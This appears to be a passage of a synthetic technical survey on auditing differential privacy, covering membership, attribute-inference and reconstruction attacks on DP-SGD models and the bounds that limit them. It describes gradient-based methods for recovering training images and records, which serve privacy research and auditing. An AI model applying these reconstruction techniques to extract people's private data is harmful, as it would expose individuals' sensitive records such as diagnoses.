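# Auditing differential privacy against attribute inference and data reconstruction

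## Differential privacy, membership inference and how an audit works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Organisations including the US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have adopted it to protect people when publishing statistics or training machine-learning models on personal records. The computation must add random noise, so that any given result is nearly as likely with or without any one person's record.

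Researchers usually explain and test differential privacy's guarantee in terms of membership, meaning whether an outsider can tell that a person's record was in the data. Some people are more concerned about what their record contains. For example, a patient's employer may know that she spent a week in a certain hospital and that the hospital trains a prediction model on every admission. The employer then already knows that her record was in the training data, so a membership attack reveals nothing new. She wants to hide one column of that record, her diagnosis, because she may lose her job if an attack extracts it from the model. Differential privacy does protect the diagnosis, but the strength of that protection is harder to state and to check. This report covers membership first because the theory starts there.

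### The definition

A mechanism M is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases an output, such as a statistic or a trained model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. The mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed here, and all the probability comes from the mechanism's noise. With δ = 0, an ε of 0 would mean the output could not depend on the data. An ε of 1 lets the probability of an event change by a factor of up to about 2.7, and an ε of 8 by up to about 3,000. δ is a small extra allowance, often around 10⁻⁵.

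"Differ in one record" has two common meanings. Under add/remove adjacency, one dataset is the other plus one record. Under substitute adjacency, the two datasets are the same size and differ in the content of one record. The same mechanism can have a different ε under each definition, since a substitution amounts to one removal plus one addition.

Substitute adjacency fits the patient's case more directly than add/remove adjacency. Two versions of the hospital's data that differ only in whether her diagnosis is diabetes or HIV are substitute neighbours, so the inequality applies to them directly. Suppose the hospital's model has ε = 1 and δ = 0 under substitute adjacency, and the employer initially thinks the two diagnoses are equally likely. Any given model is then at most e (about 2.7) times as probable under one diagnosis as under the other, and the employer guesses right at most e/(1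 + e) of the time, or about 73%. Under add/remove adjacency, the argument takes two steps, from one version to the dataset without her and then to the other version, and each step weakens the protection.

### Three attacks, and an attacker who knows almost everything

*SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks on trained models as games between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. In membership inference, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population. The attacker then uses the model to guess which it was. In attribute inference, the attacker gets part of a training record, such as a patient's age, postcode and admission date, and has to infer the missing part. In reconstruction, the attacker starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible records,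 and has to produce the whole record, exactly or within some permitted error.

Raw success rates in these games are hard to compare because guessing without the model works better in some games than in others. A membership attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, while an attribute attacker who ignores it is right 95% of the time if 95% of the patients on a ward have the same diagnosis. The baseline, κ, is the success rate of the best guess made without seeing the output. An attacker can also infer attributes from population patterns, which is called imputation. For example, a model may reveal that nearly all smokers over sixty on this ward have lung disease, and the attacker can apply that to a patient whose record was never used in training. Differential privacy is not designed to prevent imputation.

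Researchers report an advantage, which is the attacker's success rate minus some comparison rate, and they must state the comparison each time. For membership inference, it is usually the rate at which the attacker flags true members minus the rate at which it flags non-members. For attribute inference, one sensible choice is success on training records minus success on fresh records, which removes success due to imputation. Salem and colleagues report two theorems by Yeom and colleagues that relate the two attacks under this definition. Any attribute attacker can be turned into a membership attacker with the same advantage, by running the attribute attack on a record and guessing that the record is a member if the attack gets the attribute right. A membership attacker can also be turned into an attribute attacker, but the advantage is divided by m, the number of values the attribute can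 take. On this measure, protecting an attribute is never harder than protecting membership and may be much easier.

The attackers also differ in what they know. An informed attacker knows the mechanism and every record except the target's. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows this much, because its definition fixes the rest of the dataset and makes no assumption about who knows it.

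In an example from the same paper, a hospital publishes the exact number of patients who tested positive for a condition that half the population has. An attacker who knows only that population rate learns almost nothing about membership, with an advantage of at most 1/√n for n records, or 1% for ten thousand patients. The informed attacker, who already knows n − 1 of the results, can subtract them from the count and learn the last one with certainty. Resistance to ordinary membership inference therefore does not imply resistance to reconstruction by an informed attacker. If the hospital adds noise to the count, the subtraction gives the target's value plus that noise, so the protection depends on how much noise is added.

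### The guarantee as a limit on a test

That question has a clean answer in the language of hypothesis testing. The attacker sees an output and has to decide whether it came from the dataset with the target's record or from the one without it. The false positive rate (FPR), α, is the probability of answering "present" when the record is absent. The false negative rate (FNR), β, is the probability of answering "absent" when it is present, and the true positive rate (TPR) is 1 − β. Putting the event "the attacker answers present" into the definition gives

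TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed keeping the whole relation between the two errors instead of two summary numbers. Their trade-off function f(α) is the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at false positive rate α. A mechanism is f-differentially private, or f-DP, if no pair of neighbours is easier to tell apart than f allows. An attacker who answers at random has β = 1 − α, so f(α) = 1 − α is perfect privacy, and the lower the curve sags below that line the more the mechanism leaks. Ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy is the special case of a curve made of straight pieces:

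f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

The most useful curve comes from normally distributed noise. Suppose a mechanism releases a number plus such noise, and one record can shift the number by at most Δ, its sensitivity. The outputs under D and D′ then follow normal distributions with the same variance and means at most Δ apart. If the noise has standard deviation Δ/μ, telling the datasets apart is no easier than using one draw to tell N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), the normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and μ.

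The best test answers "present" when the draw exceeds a threshold. To keep the false positive rate at α, the threshold has to sit at Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A draw from the shifted curve falls below that threshold with probability

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism that meets this limit satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%.

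A single number, total variation, can also summarise the curve. It is the largest possible difference between the probabilities of the same event under two neighbouring datasets. It equals the largest value of 1 − f(α) − α, which is also the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates, so it caps the membership advantage. In the Gaussian case it is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, or 0.38 at μ = 1. If only ε and δ are known, the cap is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). With δ = 0, this is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.91 at ε = 3.

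The choice of summary can greatly change the bound a reader can derive on an attacker's success. A mechanism with μ = 1 satisfies infinitely many (ε, δ) pairs, one of which is roughly ε = 4.4 with δ = 10⁻⁵. The value of μ implies that an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives catches at most 9% of true members, while that single (ε, δ) pair only limits the attacker to 81%. Both bounds are valid, but a typical privacy claim gives only one (ε, δ) pair, so its readers can derive only the weaker bound.

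### How DP-SGD trains a model

Most of the machine-learning work on this subject concerns DP-SGD, the differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a neural network by taking a small batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in which the model's error on them rises fastest) and moving the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave DP-SGD its standard form.

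1. Draw a random batch from the training set. In the usual analysis every record enters independently with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and clip it: if its length exceeds a bound C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the model with the result.

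Without clipping, one unusual record could produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Each example's gradient must be clipped separately, whereas clipping for reasons other than privacy can usually be applied to the average. Once each example contributes at most C, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, and a step on the full dataset is a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1/σ. Using random batches strengthens the privacy guarantee because most steps don't use the target's record. Updating the model doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the update is computed from a differentially private output without using the data again.

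Privacy loss accumulates over the steps, and an algorithm called a privacy accountant tracks the total. Early accountants gave loose upper bounds. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) recounts how Abadi and colleagues' accountant brought the provable ε below 10 without any change to the algorithm being analyzed, and how a string of later papers lowered it further. A published ε therefore depends on the best available proof as well as on the mechanism, and the true leakage may be lower.

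The actual privacy loss may also be higher than the stated guarantee if the code is wrong. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected the guarantees. The bugs included miscalculated sensitivities in the preprocessing and program logic that depended on the data when it should not have.

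### A membership audit

An audit attacks a mechanism and converts the attack's measured success into an estimate of the mechanism's privacy parameter, or a lower bound on it. The standard audit uses membership inference. The auditor fixes a dataset D and picks a canary, a record chosen to make leakage easy to measure, such as a mislabeled image. The auditor then trains the model many times on D alone and many times on D plus the canary, with fresh noise each time.

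Every trained model gets a score. A simple one is how well the model fits the canary, since a model that has seen the canary will tend to fit it better. The auditor sets a threshold, answers "present" for each model whose score lies above it, and counts the mistakes. Say that 30% of the models trained with the canary land above the threshold, and 1% of those trained without it. Ignoring δ, which is negligible here, the inequality 0.30 ≤ e^ε × 0.01 gives

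ε ≥ ln(0.30/0.01) = ln 30 ≈ 3.4.

If the developer claimed ε = 2, the proof or the program contains an error. The corresponding inequality for "absent" answers gives only ln(0.99/0.70), about 0.35, at these rates, so the auditor uses the first inequality.

The 30% and 1% are estimates from a finite number of runs, and error in the 1% matters most because it is the denominator. The auditor therefore replaces both rates with pessimistic limits, usually Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from the exact binomial distribution. With a thousand models on each side and 95% confidence overall, the true positive rate could be as low as 27.2% and the false positive rate as high as 1.8%, which lowers the bound from 3.4 to 2.7. With a hundred models on each side and the same observed percentages, the bound drops to about 1.4.

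An auditor who has reason to believe that the mechanism's trade-off curve is Gaussian can infer a much larger ε from the same data, although the inference fails if the curve is not Gaussian. Rates of 30% and 1% correspond to μ = Φ⁻¹(0.99) − Φ⁻¹(0.70) ≈ 1.8, and a Gaussian mechanism with that μ has an ε of about 8.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (again before allowing for sampling error). This is higher than 3.4 because a Gaussian curve through the measured point implies far worse leakage on events rarer than those the attack recorded, and ε at a tiny δ depends on those rarer events.

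The auditor has to choose a threshold, and a common practice in the literature is to try them all and report the one that gives the largest bound. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that this makes the stated confidence level invalid. They simulated a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ and audited it ten thousand times in each of several settings. In the worst setting, the bounds exceeded the true value 19.4% of the time, although the confidence level allowed at most 5%.

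They also recomputed five published audits that had picked the threshold this way, using valid methods such as choosing the threshold on one part of the runs and computing the bound on the rest. The bounds fell by between 5% and 93%. The largest drop was in an audit of a model with a theoretical ε of 1, where the average bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Some of the drop comes from the caution built into the valid methods, so it overstates the error in the old figures. Those figures are still reasonable estimates of leakage, but they are not guaranteed bounds, and older audit results in this field should be read with that caveat.

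Training thousands of models is infeasible for large networks. Newer audits use a single training run, flip a coin to decide whether to include each of many canaries, and count how many of these choices the attacker guesses correctly. This takes much less computation but has so far given weaker results. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, reviewed 45 audits and found that the best single-run lower bound on ε for DP-SGD was about 4.5 when the theoretical ε was 8, even with access to every intermediate model.

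Whatever the design, the result is a floor. A low number can mean that the mechanism leaks little, or that the attack was poor.

### Turning a reconstructor into a test

Everything so far concerns telling two datasets apart. A limit on how well an attacker can do this also limits how well they can recover the patient's diagnosis, because anyone who can recover a record can also tell datasets apart.

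A program that reconstructs the target's record from the model can be turned into a membership test. An auditor picks two candidate records, z₀ and z₁, chooses one by coin flip, and trains a model on the rest of the data plus the chosen record. The auditor then runs the reconstructor and guesses whichever candidate is nearer to its output. If the reconstruction is off by less than half the distance between the candidates, the guess is right. A reconstructor that gets this close with probability γ therefore gives a test that is right with probability at least γ, and the test's advantage over a coin flip, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 2γ − 1. That advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of trained models, which is at most 0.46 at ε = 1 and δ = 0 under substitute adjacency. So γ cannot exceed 0.73, the same figure as for the patient with two possible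 diagnoses.

The argument weakens when there are more than two possible records. Salem and colleagues extend it by drawing both candidates from the prior and guessing by coin flip whenever the two are too close together to tell apart. If η is the permitted reconstruction error and a is the smallest probability, over all possible first candidates, that the second lies more than 2η away, the test has an advantage of at least 2a(γ − ½).

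Suppose a record has a million equally likely values and an attack recovers the exact value one time in ten. That is 100,000 times better than blind guessing and a serious privacy failure, yet γ − ½ is negative, so the formula gives no information. The problem is how this test uses the reconstructor. A better test compares how often the attack recovers the target with how often a blind guess would, and the formal bounds on reconstruction build on that comparison.

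Even a better conversion need not give an exact bound on reconstruction. Telling two datasets apart means answering one yes-or-no question, whereas reconstruction means picking the right record out of perhaps millions. The obvious way to turn a membership attack into a reconstruction attack is to pick a possible record at random and test whether it was in the data, but this divides the attacker's advantage by the number of possible records. So a mechanism might let an attacker distinguish neighbouring datasets as well as its ε allows, without letting any attacker reconstruct records at the rate the bound permits.

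### Two meanings of "tight"

Papers on auditing often use the word "tight", which has two meanings. One is that a mechanism's stated privacy parameter is exact, so some attacker can tell some pair of neighbouring datasets apart as well as the parameter allows. The plain Gaussian mechanism is tight in this sense. Dong and colleagues show that when two datasets' statistics differ by the full sensitivity, the best attacker's error rates match the Gaussian trade-off curve at every false positive rate.

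How closely an audit of DP-SGD matches the proven privacy bound depends on what the attacker sees. The standard proof assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, because nobody knows how to prove a general guarantee without that assumption. Auditors who have that access and can replace real gradients with ones they designed have measured privacy loss that matches the bound. For auditors who can only add a record and look at the finished model, Annamalai and colleagues found a match only for simple logistic regression. The remaining gap could come from attacks that are too weak or from a proof that overestimates what attackers can learn from the final model alone.

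The other question is whether the conversion from ε, or from f, to attack success is exact, meaning that when the privacy parameter is correct and exact, some attacker infers attributes or reconstructs records as often as the bound allows. The answers to the two questions are independent. For example, the Gaussian mechanism has an exact μ, but the conversion through 2a(γ − ½) would still be very loose for it. If a careful reconstruction attack falls short of its theoretical limit, the attack might be weak, the true ε might be smaller than the stated one, or the conversion might be loose, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

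Experiments on the second question are scarce. In the review by Annamalai and colleagues, whose literature search dates from January 2025, two of the 45 audits used attribute inference and one used reconstruction. Nearly all the others either tested membership or directly compared the outputs on two neighbouring datasets. One practical reason is that a membership auditor flips the coin that decides membership and so knows the baseline is one half, while an attribute auditor has to work out how well someone could have guessed the answer without the model. The one reconstruction audit avoided this problem by drawing each canary uniformly from a fixed list of k candidates, which makes the baseline exactly 1/k.

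## Reconstructing training images from models trained with DP-SGD

Much of the theory of reconstruction under differential privacy comes from work on image classifiers. Photographs are a convenient test case because anyone can see whether a reconstruction worked.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) examines how well an attacker who has the trained model's weights and knows all but one of the training images can recover the remaining image.

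The attack uses one neural network to invert the training of another. The attacker adds an image of their own to the known records, trains a model on the result, and stores the model's weights with the image. The attacker repeats this thousands of times and uses the resulting pairs to train a second network, the reconstructor, which takes weights as input and produces an image. Given the weights of the released model, the reconstructor outputs a guess at the missing image.

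Balle and colleagues tried this on 1,000 targets from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They compared each reconstruction's mean squared error per pixel with that of the closest image the attacker already had. On CIFAR-10 the average error was 0.0049 for the reconstructions and 0.0291 for the closest known image. On MNIST the figures were 0.0089 and 0.0232. The attack worked as well when the CIFAR-10 model had 50,000 other training images as when it had 5,000.

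These models had no privacy protection, and the attacker knew their random initial weights. Without that knowledge the attack failed on both datasets, and even five million practice models did not make it work on MNIST. It also failed against MNIST models trained with DP-SGD, at values of ε much too large to stop membership inference. With strong privacy, the reconstructor still produced realistic but incorrect digits.

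This attack may simply cope badly with noise, so showing that a large ε protects images takes a limit that holds for every attack.

### Reconstruction robustness and the first bounds

Balle and colleagues' definition fixes every record except the target's. The target Z comes from a prior π, which also carries whatever the attacker already knows about it. The developer trains on all the records, and an attack R turns the output θ into a guess. Someone has to choose an error function ℓ and a tolerance η that together define success. For a photo of a car, success might mean getting the number plate right whatever the background looks like. The mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust, or (η, γ)-ReRo, if for every fixed dataset and every attack

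P[ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ.

Here, the baseline κ is the highest value of P[ℓ(Z, z₀) ≤ η] over all fixed guesses z₀. No mechanism can reduce γ below κ, so the gap between them is what matters.

With pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0) a bound follows almost at once. Suppose the developer had trained on some fixed stand-in record instead of the target's. The model would then contain no information about the target, and the attack would succeed with probability at most κ. Putting the real target back multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε. So the mechanism is ReRo with

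γ = κe^ε.

This bound is useful only for small ε or very small κ. If the attacker has a shortlist of ten equally likely images, κ is 0.1 and the bound is 27% at ε = 1 and 74% at ε = 2. Above ε = ln 10, about 2.3, it exceeds 100%. For the hospital patient with two possible diagnoses, it is useless from ε = 0.69, although the direct argument in the previous section limited the employer to 73% at ε = 1. With a million equally likely values, it stays below 100% until ε = 13.8. Balle and colleagues point to an older result that is tighter for finite lists. For k equally likely records, it gives a bound of e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε), which never exceeds 1. At ε = 1 this gives the same 73% for the patient, and at ε = 2.3 it gives 53% for the ten images.

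DP-SGD does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any ε, because Gaussian noise occasionally produces an output that is enormously more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) handles this by limiting an average. A mechanism is (α, ε)-RDP, for some α > 1, if every pair of neighbours satisfies

E[(P[M(D) = θ] / P[M(D′) = θ])^α] ≤ e^((α−1)ε),

where the average is over outputs θ of M(D′). A huge ratio is acceptable here as long as it is rare enough. A higher α gives rare outputs more weight, and as α goes to infinity the condition turns into pure ε-differential privacy. The ε in this definition changes with α and is not the ε of an (ε, δ) claim. For T full-batch steps of DP-SGD with noise multiplier σ, under add/remove adjacency, it is αT/(2σ²). A mechanism whose Rényi ε is at most ρα for every α is called ρ-zero-concentrated differentially private,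 or ρ-zCDP, so full-batch DP-SGD has ρ = T/(2σ²).

Balle and colleagues proved that an (α, ε)-RDP mechanism is ReRo with

γ = (κe^ε)^((α−1)/α).

Any α for which the guarantee holds will do, so the developer picks the one that gives the lowest γ. For a ρ-zCDP mechanism the best choice leads to

γ = exp(−(√ln(1/κ) − √ρ)²) if ρ < ln(1/κ),

and to no bound at all for larger ρ. With ten candidates the formula stops working at ρ = 2.3, which for full-batch DP-SGD corresponds to an ε of about 10.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. It is of little use some way before that, since at ε = 10 it already allows the attacker 99%.

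The same formula may explain why the attacks failed. Suppose the attacker knows only that the target lies in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a guess counts as a success if it falls within distance η of the target. Then κ = η^d, and ln(1/κ) grows in proportion to d. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with η = ½ the baseline κ is e^(−543), and multiplying it by e^ε makes no practical difference until ε is in the hundreds. Real attackers know much more, at the very least that the image shows a digit, so their κ is larger.

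### A bound from information theory

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, took a different route for data that can take only M distinct values. They asked how much information the model carries about the target, and how often someone with that much information must still guess wrong. Fano's inequality answers the second part. Let X be the target's value, Y the model and t the probability that the attacker's guess is wrong. Then

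H(X) − I(X;Y) ≤ h(t) + t·ln(M − 1).

H(X), the entropy of the target, measures the attacker's initial uncertainty, and I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the average amount by which seeing the model reduces that uncertainty. h(t) = −t ln t − (1 − t) ln(1 − t) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Guo and colleagues showed that I(X;Y) is at most the mechanism's Rényi ε at α = 1. Substituting that limit for I(X;Y) and finding the smallest t that satisfies the inequality gives the lowest error rate any attacker can reach.

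They report the result as a normalised advantage, (success − κ)/(1 − κ), which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for certain success. When all M values are equally likely, the largest ε that holds an attacker to a given advantage grows roughly in proportion to ln M. For a secret ten-digit number, ln M is about 23, so even a fairly large ε leaves the attacker with far less information than they need to identify the number. The bound no longer restricts the attacker's success once the limit on the mutual information reaches H(X).

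In one test, which resembles the hospital case, they fitted a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin and added Gaussian noise to its coefficients. The attacker knows every other patient's data and everything about the target except which of three variants of a gene she carries. An attacker who always guesses the most common variant is right 36.7% of the time. At a noise level that raised the model's prediction error only moderately, the bound on the normalised advantage was close to 0.1, so no attacker could be right more than about 43% of the time. The same noise corresponds to an ε of about 2, at which κe^ε is far above 1.

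### The blow-up function

Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, improved the attack and the bound together until they nearly met.

Hayes and colleagues first gave the attacker the noisy gradient from every step, as the privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes, whereas the reconstructor network used only the final weights. The attacker subtracts the known images' gradients from each noisy gradient, then searches for an image whose own gradients best match what is left. At large ε, the reconstruction error was orders of magnitude lower than the reconstructor network's. However, the attack only started to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

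That attacker begins with no idea what the picture shows. For the rest of the work, Hayes and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the target is one of n equally likely candidates and has to name the right one, so that κ = 1/n. With n = 2 this is close to membership inference, and a larger n means the attacker knows less. A four-digit number on a licence plate, for instance, has 10,000 candidates.

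Their bound does not go through ε at all. Let Q be the distribution of outputs when the target's record is left out, and P the distribution when it is included. The blow-up function is

B_κ(P, Q) = the largest P[E] over all events E with Q[E] ≤ κ.

B_κ(P, Q) is the true positive rate of the best membership test whose false positive rate is κ, or 1 − f(κ) in terms of the trade-off function. Hayes and colleagues proved that if P and Q are the worst-case pair for the mechanism, no reconstruction attack can succeed with probability greater than B_κ(P, Q).

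This follows from comparing the attack on models trained with and without the target. When a particular target z is left out of the training data, the guess lands close enough to z with some probability κ_z. Because the model then contains no information about the target, the average of κ_z over the prior is at most κ. Including z in the training data can raise the probability from κ_z to at most the blow-up function's value at κ_z. The blow-up function is concave in κ, so its average over all targets is at most its value at the average κ_z, which is at most B_κ.

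Applying this to DP-SGD requires the worst-case P and Q. A trained network may have millions of parameters, but Mahloujifar and colleagues showed in 2022 that a pair of distributions over only T numbers, one per training step, is at least as easy to tell apart as the outputs of DP-SGD on any two neighbouring datasets. The numbers are scaled so that the clipping bound is 1. Under Q, the target is absent and each number comes from N(0, σ²). Under P, each number comes from N(1, σ²) if that step's batch includes the target, which happens with probability q, and from N(0, σ²) otherwise. Since the attacker does not know which batches included the target, P is a mixture of 2^T normal distributions, one for each possible set of steps whose batches included it.

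If every step uses the whole dataset (q = 1), the mixture collapses to a single normal distribution and the bound has a closed form,

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

For smaller q Hayes and colleagues estimated it by simulation, usually with a million samples:

1. Draw N samples from Q.
2. For each sample compute the ratio of its density under P to its density under Q.
3. Sort the ratios and keep the largest κN of them.
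4. Add these up and divide by N.

The kept samples form the event that a likelihood-ratio test would choose, which has the highest probability under P of any event with the same probability under Q. Weighting the samples by the ratio converts the event's probability under Q into its probability under P. The calculation takes a fraction of a second on a laptop.

Hayes and colleagues compared the result with the Fano bound for a single full-batch step. The table shows upper limits on the normalised advantage. The middle column uses a simulated value for the mutual information, which is more accurate than Guo and colleagues' formula.

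| Candidates | σ | Fano bound | Fano bound, simulated information | Blow-up function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.976 | 0.771 | 0.737 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.274 | 0.184 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.549 | 0.362 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.346 | 0.210 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.024 |

The blow-up function gives the lowest limit in every row, and its advantage grows with the number of candidates. However, the values in the last column are simulated and can fall below the true bound, so they are not strictly guarantees. The error is small for 100 candidates and σ = 1, where the simulation gives 0.077 and the closed form gives 0.083.

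### An attack that nearly reaches the bound

An attacker with a shortlist of candidate images does not have to search all possible images. At each training step, the attacker computes each candidate's clipped gradient and takes its inner product with the noisy gradient left after subtracting the known records' gradients. The attacker then sums each candidate's inner products over all steps and picks the candidate with the highest total.

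Suppose clipping shortens every gradient to length C. The right candidate's inner product then has mean C² at each step. A wrong candidate's mean is lower, and about zero if its gradient is at right angles to the target's. Both inner products have standard deviation C²σ. Over T steps, the difference in means grows with T while the noise grows with √T, so the right candidate becomes easier to identify as training continues.

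In the main experiment, Hayes and colleagues took a large image network pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned only its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 full-batch steps. The attack had ten candidate images to choose from. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the model classified 61.9% of test images correctly at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100. The best non-private model in this setting reached 93.9%.

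The closed-form bound limits any attacker's success rate to about 16% at ε = 1, 76% at ε = 10 and practically 100% at ε = 100. Over 10,000 trials, the attack came close to this bound at all three settings. The earlier Rényi bound was uninformative at the two higher values. So at ε = 10, which many practitioners consider reasonable, an attacker with a shortlist of ten can pick out the right photograph most of the time, although the search without a shortlist needed an ε above 1,000 on the same kind of images.

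For full-batch DP-SGD with all gradients visible, a better attack could not remove the whole gap between the success rate and the bound. If the ten candidates' gradients are equally long and all at right angles to each other, picking the candidate with the highest total is the best possible strategy. At ε = 10 it succeeds about 67% of the time, against a bound of 76%. The bound is loose here because the proof assigns each candidate its own most favourable event, with probability 10% under Q. These ten events overlap, and an attacker who sees an output in the overlap can still name only one candidate. With two candidates whose gradients point in opposite directions, there is no overlap and the bound is exact.

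Hayes and colleagues also tested a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, varying the shortlist from 2 to 2,048 candidates. The attack's success stayed fairly close to the bound up to about 1,000 candidates as long as ε was below 10, but the gap grew for longer lists and larger ε. One plausible reason is that a long list of digits contains many near-duplicates with nearly parallel gradients, which the bound does not account for.

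The clipping bound also affected how well the attack worked. At a bound of 0.1, DP-SGD shortened every gradient and the attack almost reached the theoretical limit. At a bound of 1, many gradients were too short to need clipping. Their average length fell from 0.9 at ε = 1 to 0.5 at ε = 40, and the attack fell further below the limit. The theory assumes that the target's gradient always has the full permitted length, so Hayes and colleagues conjecture that targets with shorter gradients are safer than the theoretical limit implies. Increasing the network's size from 8,000 to 800,000 parameters made almost no difference.

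### The same ε can mean different risks

When batches are random, the target contributes to only about qT of the T gradients, so summing all T inner products mostly adds noise. Hayes and colleagues therefore changed the attack to sum only the largest qT inner products for each candidate. At q = 0.02, this brought the attack fairly close to the bound again.

They then trained MNIST models for 100 steps at different sampling rates q, adjusting the noise to keep the privacy guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With ten candidates and q = 0.01, the bound on reconstruction success was about 20%, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. With q = 0.99, the bound was about 35%, and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. A blind guess succeeds 10% of the time, so the attacker's gain over guessing was about four times as large at the higher sampling rate, under the same (ε, δ) guarantee.

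This is because ε and the reconstruction risk depend on different parts of the trade-off curve. In the full-batch case, the straight line for (ε, δ) = (4, 10⁻⁵) touches the curve at a false positive rate of about one in a million. An attacker's success at picking the right one of ten candidates depends on the curve at a false positive rate of one in ten. The curves of two mechanisms can agree at the first rate but differ greatly at the second.

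The sampling rate changes the shape of the curve. At q = 0.01 over 100 steps, there is a 37% chance that no batch includes the target, in which case even an attacker who sees every gradient can only guess. When a batch includes the target, less noise hides it, because the privacy accounting requires less noise per step at low sampling rates. The leakage is therefore concentrated in a minority of runs. The value of ε at a tiny δ depends heavily on these runs, while an attacker's average success also includes the runs that leak nothing.

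An auditor who has confirmed that a model satisfies ε = 4 therefore cannot say how often an attacker would reconstruct a record. For that, the auditor needs the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps, or equivalently the whole trade-off curve. Developers also have to weigh accuracy against protection from reconstruction when they choose a batch size. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption*, discussed below, notes that large batches are better for accuracy because of the way noise accumulates in DP-SGD. For a fixed ε, however, large batches also help a reconstruction attacker more.

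### Later work on the limits of the 2023 result

*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) replaced the simulation by treating the blow-up function as a hypothesis test and bounding γ directly. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proved the general form of the bound, 1 − f(κ), for any mechanism with a known trade-off curve f.

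The shortlist is a more serious restriction. The bound holds for any prior, but Hayes and colleagues showed that an attack nearly reaches it only when the attacker has a finite list that is certain to contain the true record. Such a list is more realistic for a diagnosis or a licence plate than for a photograph.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) tested the same attack without putting the target on the list. The attacker instead uses a separate sample of images to estimate what the target might look like. Bourne and Allison attacked a simple linear model in which each example's gradient is the image itself, once after a single full-batch step and once after 100 steps with a sampling rate of 0.02. Both runs had the same upper limit on how much information training reveals about the target, and the attack was scored by average reconstruction error. The mini-batch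 run was harder to exploit, which they attribute to the attacker not knowing which steps used the target. The advantage of small sampling rates therefore does not depend on comparing models at equal ε. Bourne and Allison also stress that equal (ε, δ) does not imply equal protection against reconstruction.

Small sampling rates are hard to obtain with very little data. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) studied a much weaker attacker than the one in the DP-SGD guarantee, on training sets as small as ten images. Defending against even this attacker took so much noise that the models became considerably less accurate.

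Access to every gradient is realistic in federated learning, where several parties exchange updates during training. A hospital that publishes a finished model reveals only the final weights. The 2023 bound still applies in that case, since the final weights are computed from the noisy gradients, but it may be far too pessimistic, as Bourne and Allison say of their own bound.

*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) settles the question for one simple kind of model, linear regression with output perturbation, in which the developer fits the model exactly and then adds Gaussian noise to the finished weights. Training has no noisy intermediate steps, so the privacy guarantee applies to exactly what the attacker sees.

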